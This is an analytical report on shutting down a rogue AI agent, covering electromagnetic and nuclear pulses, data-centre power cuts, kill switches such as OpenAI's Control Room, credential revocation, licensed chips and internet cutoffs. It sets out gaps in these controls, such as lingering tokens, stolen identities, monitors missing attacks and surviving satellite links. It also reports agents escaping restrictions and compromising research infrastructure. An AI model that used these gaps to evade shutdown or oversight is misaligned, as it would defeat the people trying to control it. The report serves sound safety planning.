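In open air, the field from an emitter falls in proportion to distance. It is half as strong at twice the distance and a tenth as strong at ten times the distance. If the field is *E*₀ at a distance *r*₀, then at distance *r*, behind *S* decibels of shielding, it is

*E* = *E*₀ × (*r*₀/*r*) × 10^(−*S*/20).

According to Radasky, short pulses of about 2,000 volts per metre forced computers and similar equipment to restart in experiments, and pulses of about 5,000 volts per metre destroyed chips. For an emitter as strong as Jolt, the formula gives these distances.

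| Shielding | Restart needed (2,000 V/m) | Chips destroyed (5,000 V/m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | within 2,500 m | within 1,000 m |
| 20 decibels | within 250 m | within 100 m |
| 40 decibels | within 25 m | within 10 m |

Each extra 20 decibels divides the distance by ten and the area by a hundred. The two thresholds are rough averages, and real equipment varies widely. Long cables make a computer easier to harm, while small handheld devices with no cables usually survive fields above 5,000 volts per metre. A steady beam at a single frequency can disturb computers at much lower field strengths, starting at about 30 volts per metre for older machines and 300 for some newer ones. Newer computers do better partly because limits on radio emissions have led manufacturers to improve their cases. So an emitter that only had to crash computers could reach further than the table suggests, but crashing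 them isn't enough to remove an agent.

The table also shows that an emitter able to destroy a server behind 20 decibels of shielding at 100 metres can destroy similar unshielded equipment at up to 1,000 metres. Traffic signals, parked cars and computers in wooden houses would have less protection than the target. A stronger emitter would not solve this problem. More power increases both distances in the same proportion, so the area in which unshielded equipment is at risk remains a hundred times as large as the area in which the emitter can destroy its target. Aiming the emitter helps, but the beam continues past the target building.

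### How many emitters a network would need

Estimates of the network's size depend heavily on the assumptions. The calculations here are for an emitter as strong as Jolt, with the generous assumption that it covers a full circle.

Large AI data centres are the easier case. Suppose a site has buildings covering 100,000 square metres. With 20 decibels of shielding, one emitter can destroy chips over about 31,000 square metres, so the site needs at least four. With 40 decibels, an emitter covers only about 314 square metres, so the site needs about 320. If there were 500 such sites in the world, the network would need between 2,000 and 160,000 emitters. Governments could afford the low end, and many of the largest sites stand on their own land with few neighbours to harm. Emitters inside the halls would not have to penetrate the walls, but installing them requires the cooperation of the owner,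 who could cut the power instead.

Ordinary computers are far harder to cover because they are everywhere. Towns and cities take up roughly 1 per cent of the world's land, or about 1.5 million square kilometres. Destroying chips throughout that area would take about 480,000 emitters if buildings gave no shielding, and about 48 million if every building gave 20 decibels. The real figure lies somewhere between, since brick and concrete usually give less than 20 decibels. These estimates leave out farms, ships and villages.

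The number of bystanders is a bigger problem than the number of emitters. In a city as dense as Paris, with about 20,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, more than 600 people live within 100 metres of any point. A pulse meant for one hijacked TV box would also threaten all their computers, the lifts and any medical equipment in their homes. Disabling the Kimwolf botnet's 1.8 million devices would take up to 1.8 million such pulses, because the devices are scattered among unconnected people.

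Mobile emitters, which are closer to what Critch described in April 2022, would be needed in smaller numbers but would take much longer to disable the hijacked devices. If 1,000 crews each dealt with ten devices a day, disabling 1.8 million would take 180 days, during which the agent would keep spreading. A crew that reached a device could also unplug it instead of using an emitter.

### Hardening works against the emitters

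A rogue agent that controlled its own premises could protect them with cheap and well-known measures. A commenter under Critch's post pointed out that an AI might shield its computers or find some beyond the emitters' reach. The computers may also be shielded already, because their owners have their own reasons to do it. Radasky urges companies to line rooms with metal, filter every incoming cable and switch to fibre as protection against criminals who use electromagnetic weapons. The US government gives similar advice to operators of critical infrastructure.

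This creates a conflict within Critch's proposal, which calls for better security as well as emitters. A hospital or bank that follows this advice becomes more secure, but it also gives better protection against emitters to any agent that gets into its computers through a software flaw. A government could ask companies to leave their data centres unshielded so that it could destroy them in an emergency, but this would also expose them to anyone else with an emitter. Emitters work best against the least protected computers, and a powerful agent would rarely run on those.

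### The nuclear version

A single nuclear explosion high above the ground can affect an area the size of a continent, which avoids the need for many devices. Gamma rays from the explosion strike the upper atmosphere and knock electrons loose. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, causing the electrons to emit a powerful radio pulse called a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, or HEMP.

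*Effects of Electromagnetic Pulses on Communication Infrastructure* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2024) describes three phases of a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. E1 lasts up to about a microsecond and induces high voltages in electronics and wiring, much as a non-nuclear emitter does. E2 resembles lightning. E3 can last for minutes and drives currents through long power lines, which may damage large transformers. Non-nuclear emitters have no equivalent of E3, so they can't threaten a national grid in the same way.

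Vermeer sets microwave attacks aside because they would be hard to scale worldwide, and considers a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) as a weapon of last resort. He assumes the attack would rely on E1, the fast first part of the pulse, to wreck the electronics the AI needs.

His benchmark is a peak field of 50,000 volts per metre. Larger bombs don't raise the peak much further. A higher explosion reaches a larger area but with a weaker field, so he estimates that one explosion would produce more than three quarters of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Portugal. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take about 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. By the same arithmetic, all the world's land would need about 1,500. These are rough figures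 that he read off a chart in the 2010 study. The explosions would also need to be spaced out because each one disturbs the air that the next one depends on, and nobody knows how long the gaps would have to be.

Vermeer argues that an attack makes sense only if four assumptions hold about how much it would damage electronics, how many weapons are available, how the harm to the AI would compare with the harm to humanity, and how other nuclear powers would react.

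#### Would it destroy the computers?

The attack would have to disable enough of the computers running the AI, and Vermeer thinks nobody can be sure it would without setting off a real nuclear pulse. At three quarters of the peak, the field outdoors is 37,500 volts per metre. Behind 20 decibels of shielding it falls to 3,750, which is between Radasky's thresholds for a restart and for destruction, so a server in a plain metal building might crash and then recover. This comparison is rough because Radasky's thresholds come from much shorter pulses, and a longer pulse can do damage at a lower level. In a data centre with 40 decibels of shielding, the field would be only 375 volts per metre, and many of the machines would probably be unaffected.

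There is little historical evidence of how electromagnetic pulses affect electrical equipment. On 9 July 1962, in the Starfish Prime test, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. In Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, burglar alarms and air-raid sirens went off, some street lights failed and a microwave telephone link stopped working. Later calculations suggested that the pulse drove about 140 amps through strings of street lights that would fail at about 14. But the damage was minor, and most of Hawaii's electrical equipment kept working.

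Savage and colleagues argue that Hawaii, which sceptics cite as proof that a pulse does little, is a poor guide because the islands were near the edge of the affected area, had no very long power lines and used much tougher electronics than we do now. Soviet tests over land in the same year did more harm. They disabled a telephone line above ground and a buried one more than 600 kilometres from the explosion, damaged insulators so that some power lines fell to the ground, and made diesel generators fail. The generator failures matter for data centres, which rely on diesel generators when the grid goes down.

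But the study also considers it unlikely that all the electronics in even a small region would fail at once. A small fraction of cars might have trouble, and a digital watch would be fine because it is too small to collect much energy. Computers with long cables would be affected most.

The best recent evidence concerns the power grid. In April 2019 EPRI, a research institute that works for electricity companies, published the results of a three-year project supported by more than 60 US utilities. Its researchers calculated the fields and voltages that a nuclear pulse would produce at substations. They then tested the digital relays that protect power lines by exposing them to simulated pulses and injecting surges into the cables. EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* reports that a moderately strong E1 pulse could disrupt or damage about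 5 per cent of the relays on a large grid's transmission lines, and a severe one about 15 per cent. E3 could black out several states, but the researchers found no support for the belief that a pulse would cause a nationwide blackout lasting years.

Critics think this is too optimistic. EDTF (2019), a review by the US Air Force's Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, objected that EPRI's tests gave much lower failure rates than earlier ones, that its scenarios placed the explosions where they would not produce the strongest fields, and that it wrongly implied that only megaton-sized bombs cause serious effects. The utilities that supported the work would have to pay for any protection regulators required, so they had a reason to welcome a low estimate.

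The dispute matters more to people who want to protect the grid than to anyone who wants to destroy a rogue AI. If 5 per cent of relays failed, the rest might not be able to keep the grid stable. An attack on the AI, however, would need to disable close to 100 per cent of its computers. Destroying 90 per cent of them would set back an agent that doubles every three days by only ten days, if it could find enough working computers to replace them. The critics may well be right that EPRI's figure is several times too low, but HEMP would still not be a reliable way to destroy a rogue AI.

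#### Are there enough weapons?

The attacker needs enough suitable warheads, and missiles that can carry them to the right places. Vermeer thinks the United States could probably manage this for a short list of targets, such as every data centre in one country. A worldwide attack might take hundreds of explosions. The United States has thousands of warheads, so the number isn't an obvious obstacle, but it designed and deployed them for other purposes.

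If the authorities know which data centres the agent is using, they have little reason to use HEMP, because they can deal with those buildings directly. Vermeer says they might instead cut the power to a group of data centres or a region. HEMP makes sense mainly when nobody knows where the agent is, which is also when the attack has to cover the most land.

#### Would it hurt the AI more than humanity?

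The grid is easier to harm than a well-shielded server, so the attack might cut off everyone's electricity and leave the AI's computers intact. That could still stop the AI, since its computers need electricity too, but hospitals, water pumps, food warehouses and the engineers trying to fight the AI would lose power at the same time. Fibre-optic lines resist the pulse better than metal ones, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, but undersea cables depend on powered equipment along their length. A nuclear explosion at high altitude can also leave belts of radiation that gradually damage satellites.

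Vermeer warns that the attack would be extremely counterproductive if the AI could keep operating with shielded robots or restore itself from backups. The AI he worries about most, one that could survive without human maintainers, is also the most likely to have made such preparations. A less capable AI would need people to keep its power stations and networks running, but there would be gentler ways to stop it.

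#### Would other countries retaliate?

Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from striking back. Their radars would show American missiles heading towards them or their neighbours, then nuclear weapons would explode and their communications would fail. Vermeer points out that this would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war unless the United States had persuaded them otherwise beforehand. Even allies might respond. The United States would have to convince Russia and China, within hours, that a rogue AI was real, that it was in their territory, and that they should let the United States cripple their infrastructure.

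In RAND's exercise, the participants' preferred response depended on who had attacked them. Chinese officials would have to identify the attacker while American warheads were overhead. If they believed the warning, they could shut down their own data centres without any nuclear explosions.

Vermeer concludes that the four assumptions are extremely unlikely to all hold at once, especially for a worldwide attack, and that HEMP may not be workable. That seems right, and the second and fourth assumptions are in tension. The more explosions the attacker uses to be sure of catching the agent, the more countries it hits and the more reason they have to retaliate.

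### Making chips easier to destroy

If shielding and short cables protect AI chips, somebody could deliberately make the chips more vulnerable. *voyantvoid's shortform* cites Vermeer's remark that long wires collect more of a pulse and tentatively suggests attaching long cables to graphics processors as a "cheaper and less technically complex" short-term alternative to chips with a built-in shutdown function.

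A cable has no software, so a hacker can't reprogram it, and an agent with no robots or human helpers couldn't remove it. It would also let defenders destroy the chip with a weaker pulse, which would do less harm to everything else nearby. In a field of 5,000 volts per metre, a suitably placed 10-centimetre wire picks up about 500 volts and a one-metre wire up to about 5,000.

It would be hard to make it work well, though. The cable would have to lead straight to a fragile part of the chip, with no filter or surge protector in between, so ordinary static electricity or a nearby lightning strike might destroy an expensive processor. The building's walls would still weaken the pulse unless the cable ran outside, and defenders would still need a way to generate the pulse. Criminals and hostile governments could exploit the weakness as easily as defenders, even when no agent had escaped.

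The owner could also cut off the cable with pliers. Inspectors could check for that in a few hundred large data centres, but not in millions of homes. A country that wanted to protect its chips from foreign pulses would not fit the cables at all. Where owners accept the cable and the inspections, governments could instead ask them to accept a remotely controlled power switch, which would stop the chip without destroying it or anything next to it.

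## Off switches in data centres, cloud accounts and chips

When defenders know which machine a rogue agent is using, they can usually stop it without destroying anything. They can cut the building's power, block the agent's requests to its model, close the account billed for the machine or cancel the agent's credentials. Chipmakers could also sell chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their permission to run. People call all of these kill switches, and some companies use the term loosely. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a feature that stops a badly configured agent from repeatedly processing the same record and running up the customer's bill.

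### Cutting the power

Vermeer told USA Today that a kill switch for a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy". Somebody could pull a plug, cut the power or block the internet connection.

Shutting down a large site takes a little more work, because batteries take over at once when the grid fails and diesel generators start soon afterwards. The agent could keep running until the fuel ran out, so staff have to break the circuit between the backup supply and the computers. Many server rooms already have an emergency button that does this, mainly to protect firefighters. A strong AI system may also run on many computers in different places, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* puts it.

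A power cut leaves the agent's files on the disks, as does an electromagnetic pulse that only crashes a server, so staff have to keep the machines off until they have dealt with the files.

The bigger difficulty is that a power cut also stops everything else in the building. Vermeer points out that a company that shuts down a data centre faces angry customers and possible lawsuits, and may have no rational reason to do it if it isn't liable for the damage the agent does. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, expects the problem to grow as more institutions depend on AI. He says in AFP's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that cutting off computing power would also halt all the legitimate work that relies on it, at "enormous" cost.

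### Halting one job

A narrower switch would stop the agent and leave other work running. On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced one for its research systems, called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an identification number when it starts, and sends that number with every request for model output. The requests go to the inference engine, the software that runs the model on the chips, which checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After someone tells Control Room to stop a job, the engine can take up to 35 seconds to start refusing all its requests, because engines store recent permissions to cope with the volume of traffic.

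OpenAI put the check in the engine because researchers write and constantly change the code for their own jobs, and some of it will be faulty. All jobs have to go through a few standard engines to reach a model. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the company also searches continually for jobs that bypass Control Room.

If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines refuse every request until it recovers. At launch this applied only to research on the most advanced models, though OpenAI planned to extend it within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. The rule is sensible for research, where an outage wastes time and money, but a hospital that relied on a model to monitor its patients would probably want the model to keep running if Control Room failed.

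Stopping the model may leave the underlying process running without further model output, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. An ordinary program that the agent had already started, such as one that tries passwords on other computers, could then carry on. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not released independent test results, or figures on how often it has used the switch and how many alarms were false.

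The best evidence about how OpenAI stops agents comes from a failure two months earlier. In September an agent in training used a gap in its internet restrictions to contact an outside chatbot. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. The job should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. OpenAI said this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, and staff ended the job by hand two and a half hours later. Control Room should fix the automatic stop, but it can't resolve confusion among the staff, which may have caused more of the delay.

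OpenAI already had a rule meant to prevent such confusion. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, describes a chain of monitors. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. If they find that the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

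The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to keep the agent running, which makes sense when a pause would do much less harm than an escape. But OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes between noticing the activity and raising the alert, so an agent could have about an hour before the switch stops it. In September the agent had far longer, although it is unclear whether that alert counted as one of the most serious. The rule covers training and testing in which OpenAI's stronger models use tools, and all tool use by Astra, its most capable model at the time. Monitoring increases the computing power needed for the monitored work by about 20 per cent, so a careless developer might skip it.

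OpenAI has told Axios that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But the company designed them after studying that break-in, and the next one may look different. In tests with an earlier model, Anthropic staged 40 simulated attacks and ran its monitoring on each of them ten times. According to Axios, the monitoring caught only eight of the attacks every time and missed half of them all ten times.

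Besides the switch, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models test the training environment by repeatedly trying to break out of it, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### Accounts and credentials

Most organisations don't run their own models, so they can't halt one directly. But an agent on a rented machine depends on an account, and the cloud company can suspend that account. The company only needs to know that the account is being misused, not what the agent is or who built it. The agent's files may remain in storage, and the agent can continue elsewhere if it has another account.

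A company's security staff can block an agent at a gateway, a checkpoint between the company's agents and the models they use. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that does this. Axios quotes MuleSoft's claim that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it".

MuleSoft's instructions for customers, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describe a more modest system, in which the customer has to run its own gateway, register every agent and give each one an identity. One policy flags suspicious behaviour, a person reviews it, and a second policy then blocks the agent's identity from the model. The identity must match character for character, so an agent using another agent's stolen credentials would get past the block, as would one that reached a model without going through the gateway. Staff can undo a mistaken block in seconds,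 so it is reasonable to act on a fairly weak suspicion.

CrowdStrike announced its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. An administrator has to trigger the switch, which CrowdStrike says will end an agent "at the root", keep it from starting again and cut its access to a customer's network. CrowdStrike also says the switch works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", so at launch it apparently could not end the agent's program on the laptop or server running it. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists similar products from Microsoft, Cisco and others, including one that can act automatically when an agent's security score falls too low.

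Neither MuleSoft nor CrowdStrike gives test results with these descriptions. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, accepts that a kill switch is a useful brake but told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

Cancelling an agent's credentials can also take time. Agents usually prove who they are with tokens, which are temporary digital passes issued by a login service. Okta, which runs such a service, says its kill switch never triggers automatically. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, its linked application and the server that issues its tokens, after which the agent can't get new ones. GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle* describes a smaller product in which tokens the agent already holds keep working until they expire, even after staff have permanently revoked the agent. An agent whose token had an hour left could take about 440 more actions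 at the pace of the intruder in Amazon's decoy computer.

Shorter-lived tokens reduce this problem, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends them in its interim advice of 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace this advice. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the Centre says organisations should give each agent its own identity and always be able to "pull the plug". This may mean cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the model as well as ending its program. The Centre also suggests running early experiments in office hours, when people are there to step in. These recommendations are not evidence that the measures work, but the September failure at OpenAI illustrates the value of having somebody present who knows what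 to do.

Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has done. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. The payment may still go through after the agent stops, so staff have to trace the agent's unfinished work before restarting anything.

### Chips that need permission to run

All these switches require somebody to find the agent and give an order. Axios reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a chip that would run only with a valid operating licence. The chip could check a digitally signed message with an expiry date and stop if no new one arrived in time. An agent that disconnected the chip from the network to avoid a shutdown order would then also block the chip's next licence.

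Choosing how long a licence should last would be hard. With monthly licences, an agent could run for up to 30 days after the authorities decided to stop it. If it doubled every three days, it could grow about a thousandfold in that time. Daily licences would leave it much less time, but if the licensing service failed for a day, every chip that depended on it would stop.

The Center said that versions of the technology already existed but that engineers would have to harden them against skilled attempts to bypass them. It also said that countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to put the mechanism in every such chip. Even then, chips that people already own would keep working without a licence.

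In August 2025 Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, publicly opposed building kill switches into them, arguing that hackers could exploit the switches. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress that year, dealt with checking the location of exported chips, which would help find smuggled chips but would not turn them off.

Nvidia announced a hardware watchdog called Sentry on 28 September 2026. It runs on a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic, so an agent that takes over the server's main software doesn't automatically control it. Sentry inspects what the agent sends and receives, and enforces limits on the data and tools the agent can use. Nvidia claims Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds (Business Today, *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries*). Sentry is part of a reference design,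 which other companies have to build into products before customers can buy it (The Indian Express, *Nvidia’s new platform looks to stop AI agents breaking out of control*, 2026).

Chips run without Sentry, so it is not a licence. The owner decides whether to install it and what it should block. It may work well in a new data centre run by a careful company, but it does nothing to stop an agent on an old server or a hijacked TV box.

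### Agents beyond the switch

Each of these switches controls only the systems of the person or company that owns it. A developer can stop the copies of a model on its own computers but not the copies that other people have downloaded. Papernot told AFP that if an AI spread as a worm, defenders would have to interrupt every copy at the same time, "device by device by device".

An agent can also change models. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code. If OpenAI cut the agent off, it could switch to Anthropic, then to another American provider and then to a Chinese one. He concluded that the only guaranteed kill switch would be shutting down the whole internet.

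That goes too far, because the harness needs an account with each provider and a computer to run on, and defenders can attack both. But he is right that one provider's refusal isn't enough. Suppose an agent has accounts with five providers, and each has a 90 per cent chance of blocking it. If they work independently, the chance that all five block it is only about 59 per cent. They would do much better if the first to notice the agent warned the others. Even these warnings wouldn't help if the agent had an open model running on hijacked machines.

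### Does an emitter add anything?

Even an emitter as strong as Jolt has to be within about 100 metres to destroy chips behind 20 decibels of shielding. At a large data centre, an emitter that close would usually have to stand on the owner's land or inside the building, so installing it would require the owner's permission. An owner who agreed to that could agree to a remotely controlled circuit breaker instead.

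The breaker is better in nearly every way. It stops every computer on its circuit, however well shielded, and doesn't affect the neighbours. Staff can test it during planned maintenance, whereas a realistic test of an emitter would destroy the equipment it was meant to protect. A false alarm also costs far less. Suppose a site has 50,000 AI chips worth $30,000 each, which the owner rents out for $3 an hour. Switching them off for a day would cost $3.6 million in lost rent, and destroying them would cost $1.5 billion. If stopping the agent would prevent $2 billion of damage, cutting the power is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is true exceeds about 0.2 per cent, but using the emitter is worthwhile only above 75 per cent.

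The emitter's one advantage is that a burned-out chip can't be switched on again. This would matter if an agent could close the breaker remotely, but engineers can design a breaker that, once open, needs a person with a key to close it.

The case for an emitter looks stronger if the agent has taken control of the site. Gulf News notes that in July OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, and an agent that controlled the power management software could ignore a shutdown order. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, raised a similar worry in September 2025, TechRadar reported. He said safety software relies on people being able to unplug the hardware, and he wanted kill switches built into the hardware because "the models are really devious".

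But an agent that can block an order to a breaker may also be able to block the order to fire an emitter. Engineers could give the emitter a separate control line that doesn't touch the site's network, but they could do the same for the breaker, which a person can also open by hand. If the agent somehow kept people out of the building, the power company could disconnect the site from outside, and responders could stop fuel deliveries to its generators. If responders could get close enough, an emitter might shut the site down sooner than waiting for the fuel to run out.

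An owner who won't allow a breaker won't allow an electromagnetic pulse emitter either, so responders would have to bring one to the edge of the site, where shielding might block the pulse and neighbours' electronics would be at risk. Responders with legal authority could instead have the grid connection cut or enter the building. In a country that protects the owner, they could do neither, and using a pulse would be an attack on a state. Licensed chips would be more useful than a breaker or an emitter in this situation, because the maker would have built in the control before the owner bought them.

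Vermeer warns that some owners may also agree to a switch and then hesitate to use it. An outside authority could control a breaker as easily as an emitter, and bills in the US Congress would let the government order some shutdowns.

This leaves a small set of sites where a portable emitter might be the best tool. Such a site would have its own power supply, so that nobody could quickly cut it off, and people or machines keeping responders out. It would also have few neighbours, walls that the agent had not shielded, and a government willing to allow the emitter's use.

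## Cutting internet connections

When an agent has spread to hijacked computers in many countries, no single company or government controls all of them. But its copies still need a network to reach new machines and share what they learn. In theory, Nguyen's guaranteed kill switch, a shutdown of the whole internet, would cut them off. It is much more realistic to disconnect a hospital, power grid or country that has prepared to run without outside connections for a while.

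### How traffic finds its way

The internet consists of many thousands of separate networks, each run by an organisation such as a phone company, a university or a cloud provider. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to their neighbours which blocks of numerical addresses they can reach. The neighbours pass these announcements on until routers across the internet have a route to those addresses. If a network withdraws its announcements, other networks can no longer send traffic to it. A few very large companies, called backbone or Tier 1 providers, carry traffic between the other networks.

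The Domain Name System (DNS) translates the names people use into numerical addresses. To visit a website, a computer requests the address from a server called a resolver. If the resolver has no stored copy of the address, it can start with a root server, which lists the servers that hold records for endings such as .com and .de, and work down from there to the website's own records.

Internet traffic depends on cables and buildings. Networks connect to one another at internet exchange points, and undersea cables carry more than 99 per cent of the traffic between continents.

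### Why nobody can switch off the whole internet

Vermeer examined BGP, DNS and the physical connections as ways to shut down the internet, again considering only what the United States could do alone and quickly.

If every backbone provider withdrew its routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But nobody publishes a definitive list of these companies, and Vermeer thinks most are probably based outside the United States. The US government would have to gain control of nearly all of them at once. If it controlled only the American ones, it might cut off the United States and leave the agent's copies elsewhere connected to each other. Automatic systems that watch for routing mistakes might also reverse the change. Even if the withdrawal succeeded, a capable agent might set up new routes through smaller networks and private links.

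DNS looks easier to shut down because only 12 organisations run the 13 root servers. Nine are headquartered in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But each "server" is a group of machines, and there are nearly 2,000 machines worldwide. Turning them all off would have little effect at first, because resolvers would keep using stored DNS records. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day.

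The delay matters less than the fact that software doesn't need domain names. Vermeer calls DNS "a solution to a human problem". Most people wouldn't know how to reach their bank's website without its domain name, but an agent that has stored the numerical addresses of its other copies can contact them directly.

Germany experienced this on a small scale on 5 May 2026, when the registry for .de names changed the keys it uses to sign its records and began issuing invalid signatures. Resolvers that check signatures rejected every .de name until late that evening, according to *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026). Websites seemed to vanish, email bounced and apps timed out. The computers behind those names were still running at the same addresses, so a program that knew the addresses could have reached them.

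Disconnecting the cables would be more thorough, but there are too many of them. *Bitcoin Under Stress* (Wu and Neumueller, 2026) lists 658 undersea cables, 570 of them in service. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything in time to stop a rogue AI. Even trying to disconnect the exchange points, more than 1,000 of which are active, would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every government.

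Traffic is concentrated enough for a smaller effort to do a lot of damage. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most of the world's traffic. Satellites, connections within countries and the private cables of large technology companies would still work, so the internet would remain, but it would be slow and patchy.

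Bitcoin, whose software runs on thousands of computers around the world with nobody in charge, provides some evidence of how a scattered network copes with cut connections. Wu and Neumueller simulated cable failures to find how many it would take to disconnect more than 10 per cent of the computers with visible locations from the main network. If cables failed at random, between 72 and 92 per cent of them had to fail, depending on the year. If the most important cables failed first, 20 per cent was enough. Of the 68 real faults that the researchers verified, 87 per cent affected fewer than 5 per cent of the computers.

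Removing the hosting and internet companies that the computers relied on was far more effective than cutting cables. Losing 5 per cent of the network's routing capacity, starting with companies such as Hetzner and Amazon, had as much effect as losing a fifth of the cables. An agent's copies might be distributed quite differently from Bitcoin's volunteer-run computers, and the simulation never cuts connections over land. Still, the result suggests that responders should call the hosting companies before they consider cutting cables. Those companies could also close the agent's accounts, which would stop the copies rather than only isolate them.

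### What happened when networks went dark

On 4 October 2021 Facebook accidentally disconnected itself from the internet. Facebook (2021) traced the outage to the system that manages the capacity of its backbone, the tens of thousands of miles of cable that link its data centres. According to BTW Media, a command meant to check that capacity during routine maintenance cut every connection in the backbone, and a bug in the tool that should have blocked the command let it through. Facebook's DNS servers then automatically withdrew their own routes. Observing from outside Facebook's network, Martinho and Strickx recorded in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* that the name facebook.com stopped working at about 15:50 UTC and came back at about 21:20.

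One command cut the network, and restoring it took more than five hours. Engineers had lost both their normal remote access and their emergency access, so they had to go to the sites, BTW Media reports. Other companies suffered too, because apps and people kept trying to connect and resolvers around the world had to handle 30 times as many queries as usual. Responders who cut a network deliberately would face the same problems unless they had kept a way to reach their own equipment.

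Governments deliberately disconnect whole countries, usually to control their own people. *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (York, 2026) reports that the number of shutdowns in 2025 broke the record set in 2024. When protests broke out during Tanzania's election on 29 October 2025, internet traffic fell by more than 90 per cent for about 26 hours, according to Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. In June 2026 Iraq shut down its internet three times, for about 90 minutes each, to stop students cheating in exams. Sudan did the same ten times in April. Polity's *Internet disruption seen in war-hit northern Ethiopia, web monitor says* (2026) reported a telecoms blackout in the Tigray region in September, as war broke out there.

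Iran's internet shutdown from 28 February to 26 May 2026 is the best documented and one of the longest. Iran can cut its connections because most of its international traffic passes through a gateway run by a single state company. In 2019 the company withdrew many of the country's BGP routes. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) probed Iranian networks from five cities abroad and found that in 2026 the company left the routes in place and discarded the traffic. To anyone monitoring only BGP, the country would have appeared to be online.

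Internet-wide scans normally find about 935,000 Iranian computers, but in late March, during the shutdown, they found 10,000 to 11,000, or roughly 1 per cent. An earlier shutdown in January had almost stopped traffic in a little over two hours (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026, *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*).

The mobile network's core equipment and the state's own backbone stayed reachable from abroad. Several other connections that seemed to survive had never run through the gateway. For example, nearly all the routes to ArvanCloud, an Iranian company that delivers web content, ran through its foreign sites, so the gateway did not control them.

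Satellites were a larger gap. Since 2022 civil rights groups had helped smuggle about 50,000 satellite terminals into Iran, Aceto and colleagues report. The government jammed them in January, and some areas lost up to 80 per cent of the data, but terminals elsewhere worked much better. People also used apps that pass messages directly between phones. Satellite connections have become common since then, and IPinfo's *The Internet Brief #2* (2026) reports that the satellite service Starlink has passed a million internet addresses.

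It was also hard to tell from outside how well the shutdown was working. From April to May, the number of computers that appeared to be online rose sevenfold, which looked like a gradual recovery. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that hardly anything had reconnected and that equipment at the gateway was sending fake replies on behalf of addresses with no computer behind them. After the shutdown ended, the fake replies pushed the count to 3.6 times its normal level. Responders would need several independent measurements to confirm that they had isolated a rogue agent.

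In each of these cases, one company or government cut off its own network. None of them tested a global shutdown, which would need many governments to act together while each lost its own connections.

### What a cut does to the agent

A copy of the agent that has its own weights and a power supply keeps running after its internet connection is cut, and can still damage the machines around it. A copy that depends on a model in another country stops, but its files stay on the disk and it can resume when the connection returns. Vermeer concludes that a shutdown could contain a rogue AI but not eradicate it, and that people would have to organise the eradication without the internet.

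A complete cut would also keep the copies from working together. If one discovered a new security flaw, it couldn't tell the others, so each would have to find its own way into new machines. The Hugging Face attack depended on a shared message board, and agents that couldn't reach it couldn't have taken assignments.

A partial cut does much less to stop this kind of cooperation, because messages are small. At one megabit per second, 100 gigabytes of weights would take about nine days to arrive. If the 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged in July averaged 10 kilobytes each, the same connection could carry all of them in about an hour and a half. A few surviving satellite links might be enough for copies to coordinate, though they would be nearly useless for sending the model itself.

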